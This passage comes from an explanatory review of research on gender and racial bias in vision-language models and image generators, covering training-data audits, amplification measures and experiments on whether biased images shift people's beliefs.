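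Another possible problem is that an AI model edited the faces. Chen and colleagues repeated the second task with 12 of the photographs, using an OpenAI image editor instead. They say the broad patterns held, but the direction of the bias often changed. For GPT-5, the salary gap favored the same gender with both editors in every job that showed a gap. For Gemini and Qwen, this was true in only half of such jobs, which is no better than chance. The sample was small, and they didn't repeat the other two tasks.

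An editor may also change more than race and gender. The researchers found that facial expressions differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12.1% of the images, though removing those images hardly affected the results for perceived safety. They didn't report a similar check for attractiveness, which could matter because Alvero and colleagues found that image generators tend to draw white faces that score higher for attractiveness than Black ones. If the editor did the same, some of the apparent racial bias could be a preference for attractive people.

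FOCUS also has only one face per group for each photograph, although people of the same race and gender can look very different. In *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, Lee and Jeon (2024) found that models' stories were more alike when the people shown had more typically Black features. In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for treating race and gender as binary. They used standardised photographs of faces that looked more or less typical of their group, and linked these visual cues to stereotyping. A test could therefore find more or less bias depending on how strongly the editor changes a face.

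### How much do uncontrolled photographs change the result?

Chen and colleagues also asked Gemini the salary and education questions about images from VisBias, a 2025 benchmark that uses ordinary photographs. The table shows how far the model's answers for each group differed from its answers for everyone.

| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
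| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, the differences were larger with ordinary photographs for every group, by about five times for Black people and 12 times for Middle Eastern people. Much of what looks like a response to race in ordinary photographs may therefore be a response to clothing or surroundings. When the researchers asked the models in FOCUS to explain each answer briefly, most explanations also mentioned the context. This is only weak support, since a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer.

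For education, the differences for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people were smaller with ordinary photographs, so uncontrolled images can hide bias as well as exaggerate it. The comparison is rough because VisBias shows different people and the measure tends to be higher for groups with fewer images.

Results from ordinary photographs are still useful because a company's users will upload pictures with real clothes and backgrounds. If the clothes and backgrounds lead a model to treat groups differently, users will experience that difference whatever its cause. Counterfactual images show whether the face itself contributes to the difference.

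### Examples in the prompt can shift the bias

Developers often include a few solved examples, such as photographs with captions, in a prompt to show a model what they want. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested whether the gender of the people in these examples affects how well six open models handle the next image.

In one task, researchers gave a model a photograph of a person at work and a phrase such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope", then checked whether it assigned "his" or "her" a higher probability. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. Eight examples that showed only women reversed the bias, making the error rate 27.2 points higher for men.

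Showing a model examples of one gender mainly increased its errors for the other. In a version of the task with two people in each picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women.

The effect was much smaller when the models wrote captions. On the larger of two caption datasets, the choice between male and female examples changed the error rate for women by at most 1.5 points. One likely reason is that the models could write "person" in a caption, which the researchers counted as correct, but had to choose between "his" and "her" in the pronoun task.

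In a third task, three of the models answered questions about images, and the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples affect gender bias only when the answer itself contains gendered words. But this task measured whether answers were correct, so it doesn't rule out an effect on judgements such as who looks rich.

Some systems automatically choose examples that resemble the new image. This didn't reduce the bias, because the pool of captioned photographs contained about twice as many men as women, so the system picked more photographs of men. Standard measures of caption quality barely changed as the bias shifted, so a developer who checked only those measures would miss the bias.

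### When do models decline to judge?

A careful answer to many of these questions would be that a photograph isn't enough to tell. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the face pairs they asked about. The model explicitly refused to answer for 87% of those, and for most of the rest it changed its choice when the order of the faces changed.

The share of pairs discarded was 9% for education and 13% for income, but 35% for perceived safety. For safety, the share of usable answers also varied by about 11 percentage points between racial groups. The win rates for safety therefore leave out many comparisons, and more for some groups than for others.

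Models rarely declined to guess a person's salary or education from a single photograph. When Chen and colleagues repeated that task five times for all 480 images, at least 99.8% of the replies were valid, possibly because the prompt demanded a single letter and offered no "can't tell" option. DeepSeek chose the same option so often that little can be learned from its answers. It looked almost unbiased on some measures because it hardly distinguished between people.

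The older models that Fraser and Kiritchenko tested usually declined to answer less than 20% of the time, but MiniGPT-4 declined about 40% of the questions about social status. Refusal rates were similar for men and women and for Black and white people.

Models can also treat people unequally by refusing to answer. In the study with 57 million answers, Howard and colleagues asked GPT-4o for words that describe the person in the picture. It refused 4–6% of the time for obese people, about five times as often as for people with other physical characteristics. They suggest that a safety filter may have blocked offensive answers, which would also make GPT-4o look less biased in their toxicity scores.

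## How much of the bias comes from the training data?

Training data can account for much of the gender bias in CLIP and early versions of Stable Diffusion. When captions containing a word mostly accompany pictures of men, the models usually link that word with men too. The evidence on race is weaker. Data filters, text encoders and later tuning may also contribute to bias. For most commercial models, outsiders can't tell how much of the bias comes from the training data, because the companies keep that data secret.

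### Who appears in the images

Researchers can study LAION because it is public. For their audit of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues retrieved 376 million images with captions in September 2022, about 91% of the original dataset. LAION distributes links to images, not the images themselves, so images become unavailable when websites remove them.

A program called YOLO11 drew a box around each person it detected. In 82.5% of 200 checked images, it had boxed every person and nothing else. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

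They then trained their own classifiers, since existing ones weren't designed for such messy pictures. For gender, three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes, with extra options for mixed groups and for people whose gender was unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest. For race, they first searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with seven groups, then kept only the people whom all three models labelled the same way. Human annotators agreed with the race labels about as often as they agreed with each other.

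About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, so men made up about 55% of the people whose gender was clear. The race classifier returned "unclear" for more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% of all boxes White, more than half of those given a racial label. That was about four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group.

Girrbach and colleagues write that the male majority in the training data explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. It may contribute, but a 55–45 split is small compared with the imbalances image generators produce for many jobs. The words that appear alongside men and women probably matter more than the totals.

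### Crime words and negative captions

To see which groups the dataset links with crime, the researchers selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its overall share of the dataset.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
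| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as expected, but they are a small part of the dataset, and white people were probably still the largest group in the crime-related images. A crime word in the caption also doesn't mean the person shown is a criminal, since they could be a victim or a police officer.

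The researchers also used a program that scores text as positive or negative. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of the captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Among racial groups, the negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

Finally, the researchers used a vision-language model to describe each person and looked for themes that came up unusually often for each group. For Middle Eastern men, these included Islam, weapons and the military. The themes for Black men included basketball and football, but also assault and injury. For white women, they included pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants.

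Some of these links could come from the labelling. The race classifier learned from images whose captions mentioned particular places and peoples, so it may judge race from settings as well as faces. If it is more likely to label a man Middle Eastern when he is holding a rifle in a desert than when he is sitting in an office, it will exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern men and weapons.

### Predicting a model's bias from its data

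A model doesn't necessarily learn every association in its training data. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether models learn gender associations, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and a smaller set of other words. For each word, they took the images that had it in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

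They then measured how strongly CLIP associates the same word with each gender:

*d* = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

A positive score means that CLIP places the word closer to women. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the study generated up to 500 images per word to get 100 that each showed one person of clear gender, then counted the women in those 100.

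The last step was to fit a straight line that predicts the model's bias for each word from the bias in the data. R² measures how well the line fits, as the fraction of the variation between words that it accounts for. For a line like this, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.80 gives an R² of 0.64.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| CLIP, tested with three different sets of images of people | 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71 |
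| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.63 |

The highest CLIP figure came from images taken from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, but the fit was weaker for the smaller set of words, which included more adjectives and other general terms.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as the data predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure is an R², which measures how well the data predict differences between words. It doesn't measure what share of the bias the data cause, or whether a model is more biased than its data. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three jobs, and a model draws women 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. The line would fit perfectly, with an R² of 1, even though for every job the model draws women 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the data.

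A good fit also doesn't prove that the counts in LAION caused the bias. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a text encoder that OpenAI trained on a different collection of web images. If both collections link "engineer" with men, the LAION counts would predict Stable Diffusion's output even if the link came entirely from the encoder. In addition, Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, while Girrbach and colleagues counted people in the smaller LAION-400M, which they expected to be similar.

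The case is stronger for the CLIP models, because they learned from LAION-400M itself. But the direct counts may not be the whole cause, because a word can also take on a gender indirectly, by often appearing near other words associated with women or men. Training otherwise identical models on versions of the data with different shares of women would be more conclusive, but Girrbach and colleagues did not train any CLIP models from scratch.

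The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The crime-related captions are therefore a plausible source of racial bias in these models, but the audit doesn't show that they caused it.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

If a model learns to imitate its training images, it should reproduce their biases without making them worse. Seshadri and colleagues therefore call it a paradox that Stable Diffusion seems to do the latter. They measured training-data amplification for 62 jobs with this formula:

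Amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated images of a job, and *T* is the percentage in the training images. The researchers left out jobs where one set of images showed mostly women and the other mostly men.

For engineers, amplification is 15 points when measured against all the training images, but zero when measured against only those whose captions don't mention gender. The second comparison is fairer, because the test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", didn't mention gender either. Women made up 40% of the engineers in the images whose captions did mention gender.

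Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics. At those rates, in a dataset of 80 male and 20 female mechanics, the captions that don't mention gender would describe 56 men and about six women, so women's share would be about 10% instead of 20%. A model trained on all 100 images may therefore link "female mechanic" with women but plain "mechanic" almost entirely with men.

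Prompts and captions differ in other ways too. In the training data, a "president" may run a company, a charity or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each job that were most similar to the prompt. The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, for each way of choosing the training images.

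| Training captions used | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both conditions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. Another test used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. Many of those captions specified a gender, which made the test easier, but average amplification was still only 2.05 points for captions that didn't mention gender.

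With both conditions applied, version 1.4's measured amplification was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" a worker, compared with 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" one. The remaining amplification was statistically significant for two of the four prompts. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that those prompts differ from the captions in subtler ways that they didn't correct for.

This explains where the skew comes from but doesn't reduce it for users, who still get a woman 10% of the time when they ask for an engineer. Developers might be able to reduce the skew by changing the captions as well as the images. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

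Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, chose their training images differently. For each of about 150 jobs, they used CLIP to search LAION-5B for pictures that resembled a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". They found 1.83 million images and compared them with 250 images per job from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

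The generated images were more skewed than the training images for 56% of jobs and less skewed for 22%. For the other 22%, the difference was at most four percentage points, which the researchers counted as no change. The margin of error for a sample of 250 images can be as large as 6.2 points, so some jobs will be in the wrong category by chance. But chance alone should produce increases and decreases about equally often, so the larger number of increases suggests that the amplification is real by this measure.

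This doesn't contradict Seshadri and colleagues, because Friedrich and colleagues didn't separate captions that mentioned gender from those that didn't. A picture captioned "female firefighter" could count toward the share of women in the training data even though the test prompt said only "firefighter", which would make the amplification look larger. On the other hand, if CLIP scores pictures of men as better matches for "firefighter", their search would have returned too many men, making the training data look more skewed and the amplification smaller.

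### More data and the label "criminal"

Developers often improve models by training them on more data. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects racial bias by comparing CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion image-text pairs.

They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Each model had to match each face with one of eight captions: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". All but the first came from OpenAI's own test of CLIP. The table shows how often each model chose "criminal", first with the smaller dataset and then with the larger one.

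| Group | Small model (ViT-B-16) | Small model (ViT-B-32) | Large model (ViT-L-14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
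| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

In the large model, more data raised the rate by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In the small models, it lowered the rate for every group, except for white women in one model. Birhane and colleagues conclude that larger datasets make racist stereotypes worse, but their results support this only for the large model.

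The gap between Black and white men grew in both models, although the rates rose in the large model and fell in ViT-B-32. In the large model, the gap grew only from 4 points to 16, because the rate for white men also rose steeply. In ViT-B-32, it grew from 10 points to 46, because the rate fell much further for white men than for Black men. Someone who looked only at the rate for Black men would think that ViT-B-32 had improved.

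With the large model, "criminal" rose for Black men by about as much as "suspicious person" fell, and "human being" hardly changed. "Human being" rose by 50 points for Asian men and fell by 56 points for white women. The share of faces that received an offensive label therefore stayed about the same for Black men but fell sharply for Asian men. This is also a racial disparity, but it differs from the overall increase in offensive labels for Black men that the rise in "criminal" suggests.

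Birhane and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact figures. They say that different labels, such as a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse the results. The two datasets also differ in more than size. LAION's creators set a lower standard for how well captions had to match images in the larger dataset, so the extra data may have been of lower quality. The models may also have differed in training details, such as the number of passes through the data.

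Evidence from other models also suggests that more data doesn't reliably remove bias. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the human tendency to judge character from faces. It found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler social biases, and that the relationships among their judgements were more like those among people's. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), the largest test so far, reached the conclusion in its title after covering 194 models trained on 24 datasets.

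### CLIP as a filter

CLIP influenced which images are in the LAION training dataset. LAION's creators collected pictures and captions from the web, used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its picture, and discarded the pairs that scored below a threshold. If CLIP is biased in how it matches captions to people, this filtering can pass that bias on to the dataset.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested the effect on CommonPool, a similar collection that its creators published before filtering it. They took 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as CommonPool's creators had done. To measure gender, they ran a sample of 100,000 images through Amazon's face analysis program, which found about 11,000 images with exactly one face each.

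There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, which means that men's share rose only from about 59% to 62%. A second way of labelling gender gave a slightly smaller increase. The filter made an existing imbalance worse, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification, but most of the imbalance came from the web pages themselves.

The filter kept a larger share of girls than of boys among children and teenagers, but a larger share of men than of women among older people. A caption with the word "career" or "technology" was more likely to pass if it also mentioned a man, and one with "queen" or "girl" if it also mentioned a woman. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mentioned other groups.

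The filter removed images of Asian people most often, followed by images of white, Latino and Black people. White people still made up most of the dataset because they were about two-thirds of the faces before filtering.

Hong and colleagues caution that CLIP may be responding to something other than the people themselves. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites with accurate captions. They also did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered data, so the study does not measure how much the filter affects a model's output.

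### CLIP as a text encoder

Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which can introduce bias a second time. The encoder learned from OpenAI's collection of 400 million captioned images. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), OpenAI has disclosed that each caption had to contain an entry from a list of common words, word pairs and names. OpenAI allowed at most 20,000 captioned images per entry so that no entry would dominate. But it never released the collection, so outsiders can't count the people in it.

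Friedrich and colleagues tested CLIP for gender associations by comparing its vectors for different kinds of images. Pictures of men were closer to pictures of science and engineering, while pictures of women were closer to pictures of art and caregiving. The differences were 0.63 standard deviations for science against art and 0.57 for engineering against caregiving. This shows that CLIP has learned the stereotypes, but it is only indirect evidence that CLIP passes them to Stable Diffusion, because the test used CLIP's image encoder and Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder.

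Wolfe and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder also learn to associate faces with character traits. In SDXL-Turbo, one of these models, the associations overlapped with racial bias. Neither study measured how much of a generator's bias comes from the encoder. Seshadri and colleagues say they also could not separate the encoder's effect from that of the training images, so some of what looks like amplification of bias in LAION could be bias from the data OpenAI used to train CLIP.

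### Tuning and signals inside the model

After the main stage of training, developers usually tune a model on smaller, selected datasets. This tuning can change whom the model draws, as Luccioni and colleagues found when they compared models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion. But the effect can be small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more training than 1.4 on images chosen for their visual appeal, and its average amplification was nearly the same.

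Tuning teaches chat models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tested whether this removes gender bias or only hides it. The researchers generated pictures of people in 15 jobs, with their faces missing or hidden, and had a person discard any that showed signs of gender. They then gave the remaining pictures to four open models.

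Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing. All four usually answered "male" when they had to choose between "male" and "female", even for some jobs done mostly by women. They labelled 88–97% of the hairdressers and 33–58% of the nurses male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. No model labelled most people in a male-dominated job female.

The researchers then measured gender associations inside the models. A model divides a picture into small patches, represents each patch as a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. At each layer, the researchers found the 20 words nearest to a patch's vector from a list of words associated with men ("father", "husband") and women ("mother", "wife"). If 15 of the 20 were words for women, the patch would score (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 (entirely male) to +1 (entirely female).

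For firefighters and construction workers, the scores were male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal faded or reversed before the model answered. Weakening the female signal in the middle layers made the model answer "female" less often, and strengthening it could change the answer from "male" to "female". This suggests that the signal affects the answer.

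To see whether tuning was responsible, the researchers compared Qwen2-VL-7B with the version from before it was tuned to follow instructions. The female signal also faded in the earlier version, but less. They conclude that the pattern comes from the main stage of training and that tuning strengthens it. This is reasonable, but it rests on one pair of models.

Simple counts of training images don't easily explain these guesses. If most florists in the training data are women, a model that followed the counts should guess "female". The researchers don't claim to know the cause, but suggest that the models may have learned the human habit of assuming that an unknown person is a man. Or the pictures may still have contained cues, such as a person's build, that the human checker missed. A smaller test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, though those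 could contain such cues too.

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate gender bias by changing one layer at a time. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, for example, a male nurse, and then repeated the question with "female". While the model processed one version of the question, they partly replaced one layer's contents with those from the other version and measured how much the answer changed.

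The later layers of the language model usually had the largest effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the last language layer accounted for 65% of the difference between the two questions on one set of photographs, compared with about 35% for layers in the image encoder. The image encoder figures are hard to interpret because the encoder never receives the question in this design. Its contents should be identical for both questions, so swapping them should have no effect.

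Even a layer with a large effect may not be a good place to reduce bias. When Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers one at a time, weakening the layer with the second-largest effect in the first test barely changed the bias. The correlation between the two tests was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with only six layers. Which layers mattered also depended on the wording of the question. The researchers say their method shows where a change affects the answer, not how the bias arose.

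### When the training data are secret

All the comparisons above between training images and outputs involve LAION or models trained on it, and even this evidence is becoming harder to check. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images in it, and many of the links in LAION-400M no longer work.

Researchers have never had access to the training data for most commercial image generators. They can measure how biased the output is, but they can't count the people in the training images, inspect the filters or compare the model before and after tuning. They often can't see how the product rewrites prompts. LAION isn't a safe substitute, because a company may have licensed other images, written new captions or deliberately changed the mix of people.

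Little can be concluded about the source of a model's bias when its training data isn't public, as with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. In Balestri's audit, about 94% of the people it drew for prompts such as "a person" were women. Google could have trained it mostly on pictures of women, tuned it to draw them more often, or added words to the prompts. Seshadri and colleagues' formula gives its amplification of the training data's bias as |94 − 50| − |*T* − 50|, where *T* is the percentage of training images that show women. Since nobody outside Google knows *T*, the amplification could be anywhere from −6 points, if every training image showed a woman, to 44 points, if the training images were evenly split.

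## Do biased images change what people believe?

Biased images can briefly shift people's associations, but the effects are usually modest and did not appear in some experiments. Most researchers have measured which groups people link with a job rather than how people treat those groups. There is little evidence that generated images make later AI models more biased about gender or race.

A degrading picture of a group may be wrong even if it changes nobody's mind, but many arguments about representational harm also claim that such pictures change beliefs. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, describe representational harm as unfair depictions that affect people's beliefs about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's experiences and status. On this view, someone who sees hundreds of pictures of male engineers comes to expect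 engineers to be men, and may later take a woman less seriously at a job interview. Experiments have mostly tested whether images change beliefs, rather than whether those beliefs then affect how people treat the group.

### Pictures of financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 100 people sets of six faces and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set had a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and each person judged 100 sets.

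Half of the participants then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They saw three pictures at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. The other half, the control group, looked at fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task. The table shows how often participants chose each group.

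| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The share of choices that went to white men rose by 5.8 percentage points after participants saw the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 points after they saw the fractals, a difference of about 7 points, or 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.02). With only 50 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. More than half of the increase came from a drop in the share that went to Asian women. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

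The pictures were misleading, since only about 44% of American financial managers were men of any race. But the choices don't show what share of financial managers participants thought were white men. Someone who thought white men were slightly more common than any other group could reasonably pick the white man every time.

The control group shows that repeating the task didn't cause the change. A third group that saw a balanced mix of financial managers would have been a better test of whether the skew did. Participants also knew the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers and then answered the same question about financial managers again, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

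### Search images and text

A better-known experiment used search results instead of generated images. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 jobs and social roles. They scored each role from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 jobs they could match with American workforce data, the average score was 0.15 in the images (about 58% men) and 0.08 in the workforce (about 54% men).

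In Google News text, the average for the same jobs was zero. This figure is less comparable because it measures how closely a job's name is associated with words such as "he" and "she" rather than counting people.

The researchers then ran an experiment that 423 American adults completed. One group looked up 22 jobs on Google Images and uploaded a picture of each. Another looked up the same jobs on Google News and uploaded a description of each. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with a job, on a scale from −1 to 1.

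On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which the text group rated −0.32 on average and the image group rated −0.62. The text group's ratings were almost the same as the control group's, probably because a written description can leave out gender more easily than a picture of a person can.

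This measure counts any move away from neutral as more bias, even if it makes a belief more accurate. For example, a participant who associated nurses more strongly with women after the search would get a higher score, although most nurses are women. Participants also chose which picture to upload and gave their rating straight afterwards, while the picture was fresh in their minds.

Finally, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Someone who links science with men should sort faster when words for men and words for science share a key. The image group linked science with men more strongly than the control group did, but not significantly more than the text group (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is.

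### Experiments that varied the generated images

Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 people in total, using pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each one. Six of the prompts were stereotypically male jobs, such as physicist, and six were stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the four pictures showed women.

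Participants then took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked brilliance with men. A higher score means a stronger link.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects and animals, such as DVDs or a bird | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| The stereotypical gender in all four pictures | 0.18 | – | – |
| The stereotypical gender in at least three pictures | 0.15 | – | – |
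| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| The opposite gender in all four pictures | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the link people made between men and brilliance. For participants who saw only the stereotypical gender, the data are compatible with an increase of at most about 0.16 standard deviations. The pictures also had no significant effect on whether people openly agreed that men are more likely to be brilliant.

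Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief look at stereotyped pictures may not strengthen a stereotype that people already hold. Differences in design may also help explain why their result differs from Glickman and Sharot's. Glickman and Sharot showed people one job 100 times and then asked about that job, whereas Sim and colleagues showed 12 jobs once each and then tested an association with brilliance, which the pictures could affect only indirectly. Because half of the 12 jobs were stereotypically female, people in the fully stereotyped group also saw as many women as men overall.

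Pictures that contradicted stereotypes did not consistently lower the score. In the first study, they lowered it by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects. In the second, the reduction was statistically significant only when compared with people who saw no pictures (p = 0.049), and in the third there was no reduction. The average reduction across the three comparisons with object pictures, weighted by sample size, was about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.12, so the true effect could be zero.

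The third study took place in February 2025, soon after the US presidential inauguration. Sim and colleagues wonder whether news about diversity policies had exhausted people. A simpler explanation is that the effect is very small or that the first result was partly luck.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) report an experiment in which inclusive sets of AI-generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, while non-inclusive sets increased them. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Labelling the images as AI-generated made no difference.

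Labeling images as AI-generated may make their bias harder to notice. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment with 495 people. Participants thought pictures of college students were less biased when the researchers introduced them as AI-generated, but this did not happen with pictures of older people.

AI can influence people more directly by suggesting how to interpret a picture. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people across four experiments to choose character traits for strangers in photographs. When participants got suggestions or descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes, their choices became more stereotyped than before. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. But the photographs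 were real and the bias was in the text, so the effect resembles following a biased hiring recommendation more than absorbing a stereotype from a picture.

### Behaviour and lasting effects

A stronger association between men and a job doesn't necessarily lead someone to reject a woman who applies for it. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio that came closer to testing this. People who saw more stereotyped images of a job favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped ones. As with the Google experiment, the images were search results, and the participants weren't filling real jobs.

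In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online images show women as younger than men across occupations, although American census data show no such pattern. In an experiment with 459 people, those who saw pictures of women in a job guessed a lower average age for people in that job, and those who saw pictures of men guessed a higher one. The researchers also asked about the ideal age for hiring someone, which is closer to a decision but still only a stated preference.

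*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* found that people choosing AI-generated content made fewer biased choices when the selection contained less stereotyped content, but that knowing about the bias didn't prevent such choices. The first result is partly automatic, because people can't choose a stereotyped picture that isn't there. It still matters for someone illustrating a website, who may take one of the first four pictures a generator offers.

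Little is known about how long any of these effects last. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their implicit association test after three days, and the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. This is some evidence that the effect persists, but they trust this test the least of their measures. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether their effect lasted.

The experiments are also much shorter than real exposure. Glickman and Sharot's participants looked at the AI pictures for two and a half minutes in total, while people may see such pictures online for years. The effects could build up over that time or fade as people meet real financial managers and see other pictures of them. In their first two studies, Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often held more sexist views (the correlation with hostile sexism was 0.21 in the second).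 This doesn't show that the generators caused those views, because some other difference between frequent and occasional users could explain the correlation.

### Do generated images make the next models more biased?

Biased pictures could also affect later AI models. People post generated images online, and developers collect them along with real photographs to train new models. If each model exaggerates the bias in its training data, the bias could grow with each generation.

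The size of the effect depends on how much of the new data is generated:

Women's share of the new data = (1 − α) × their share of real images + α × their share of generated images

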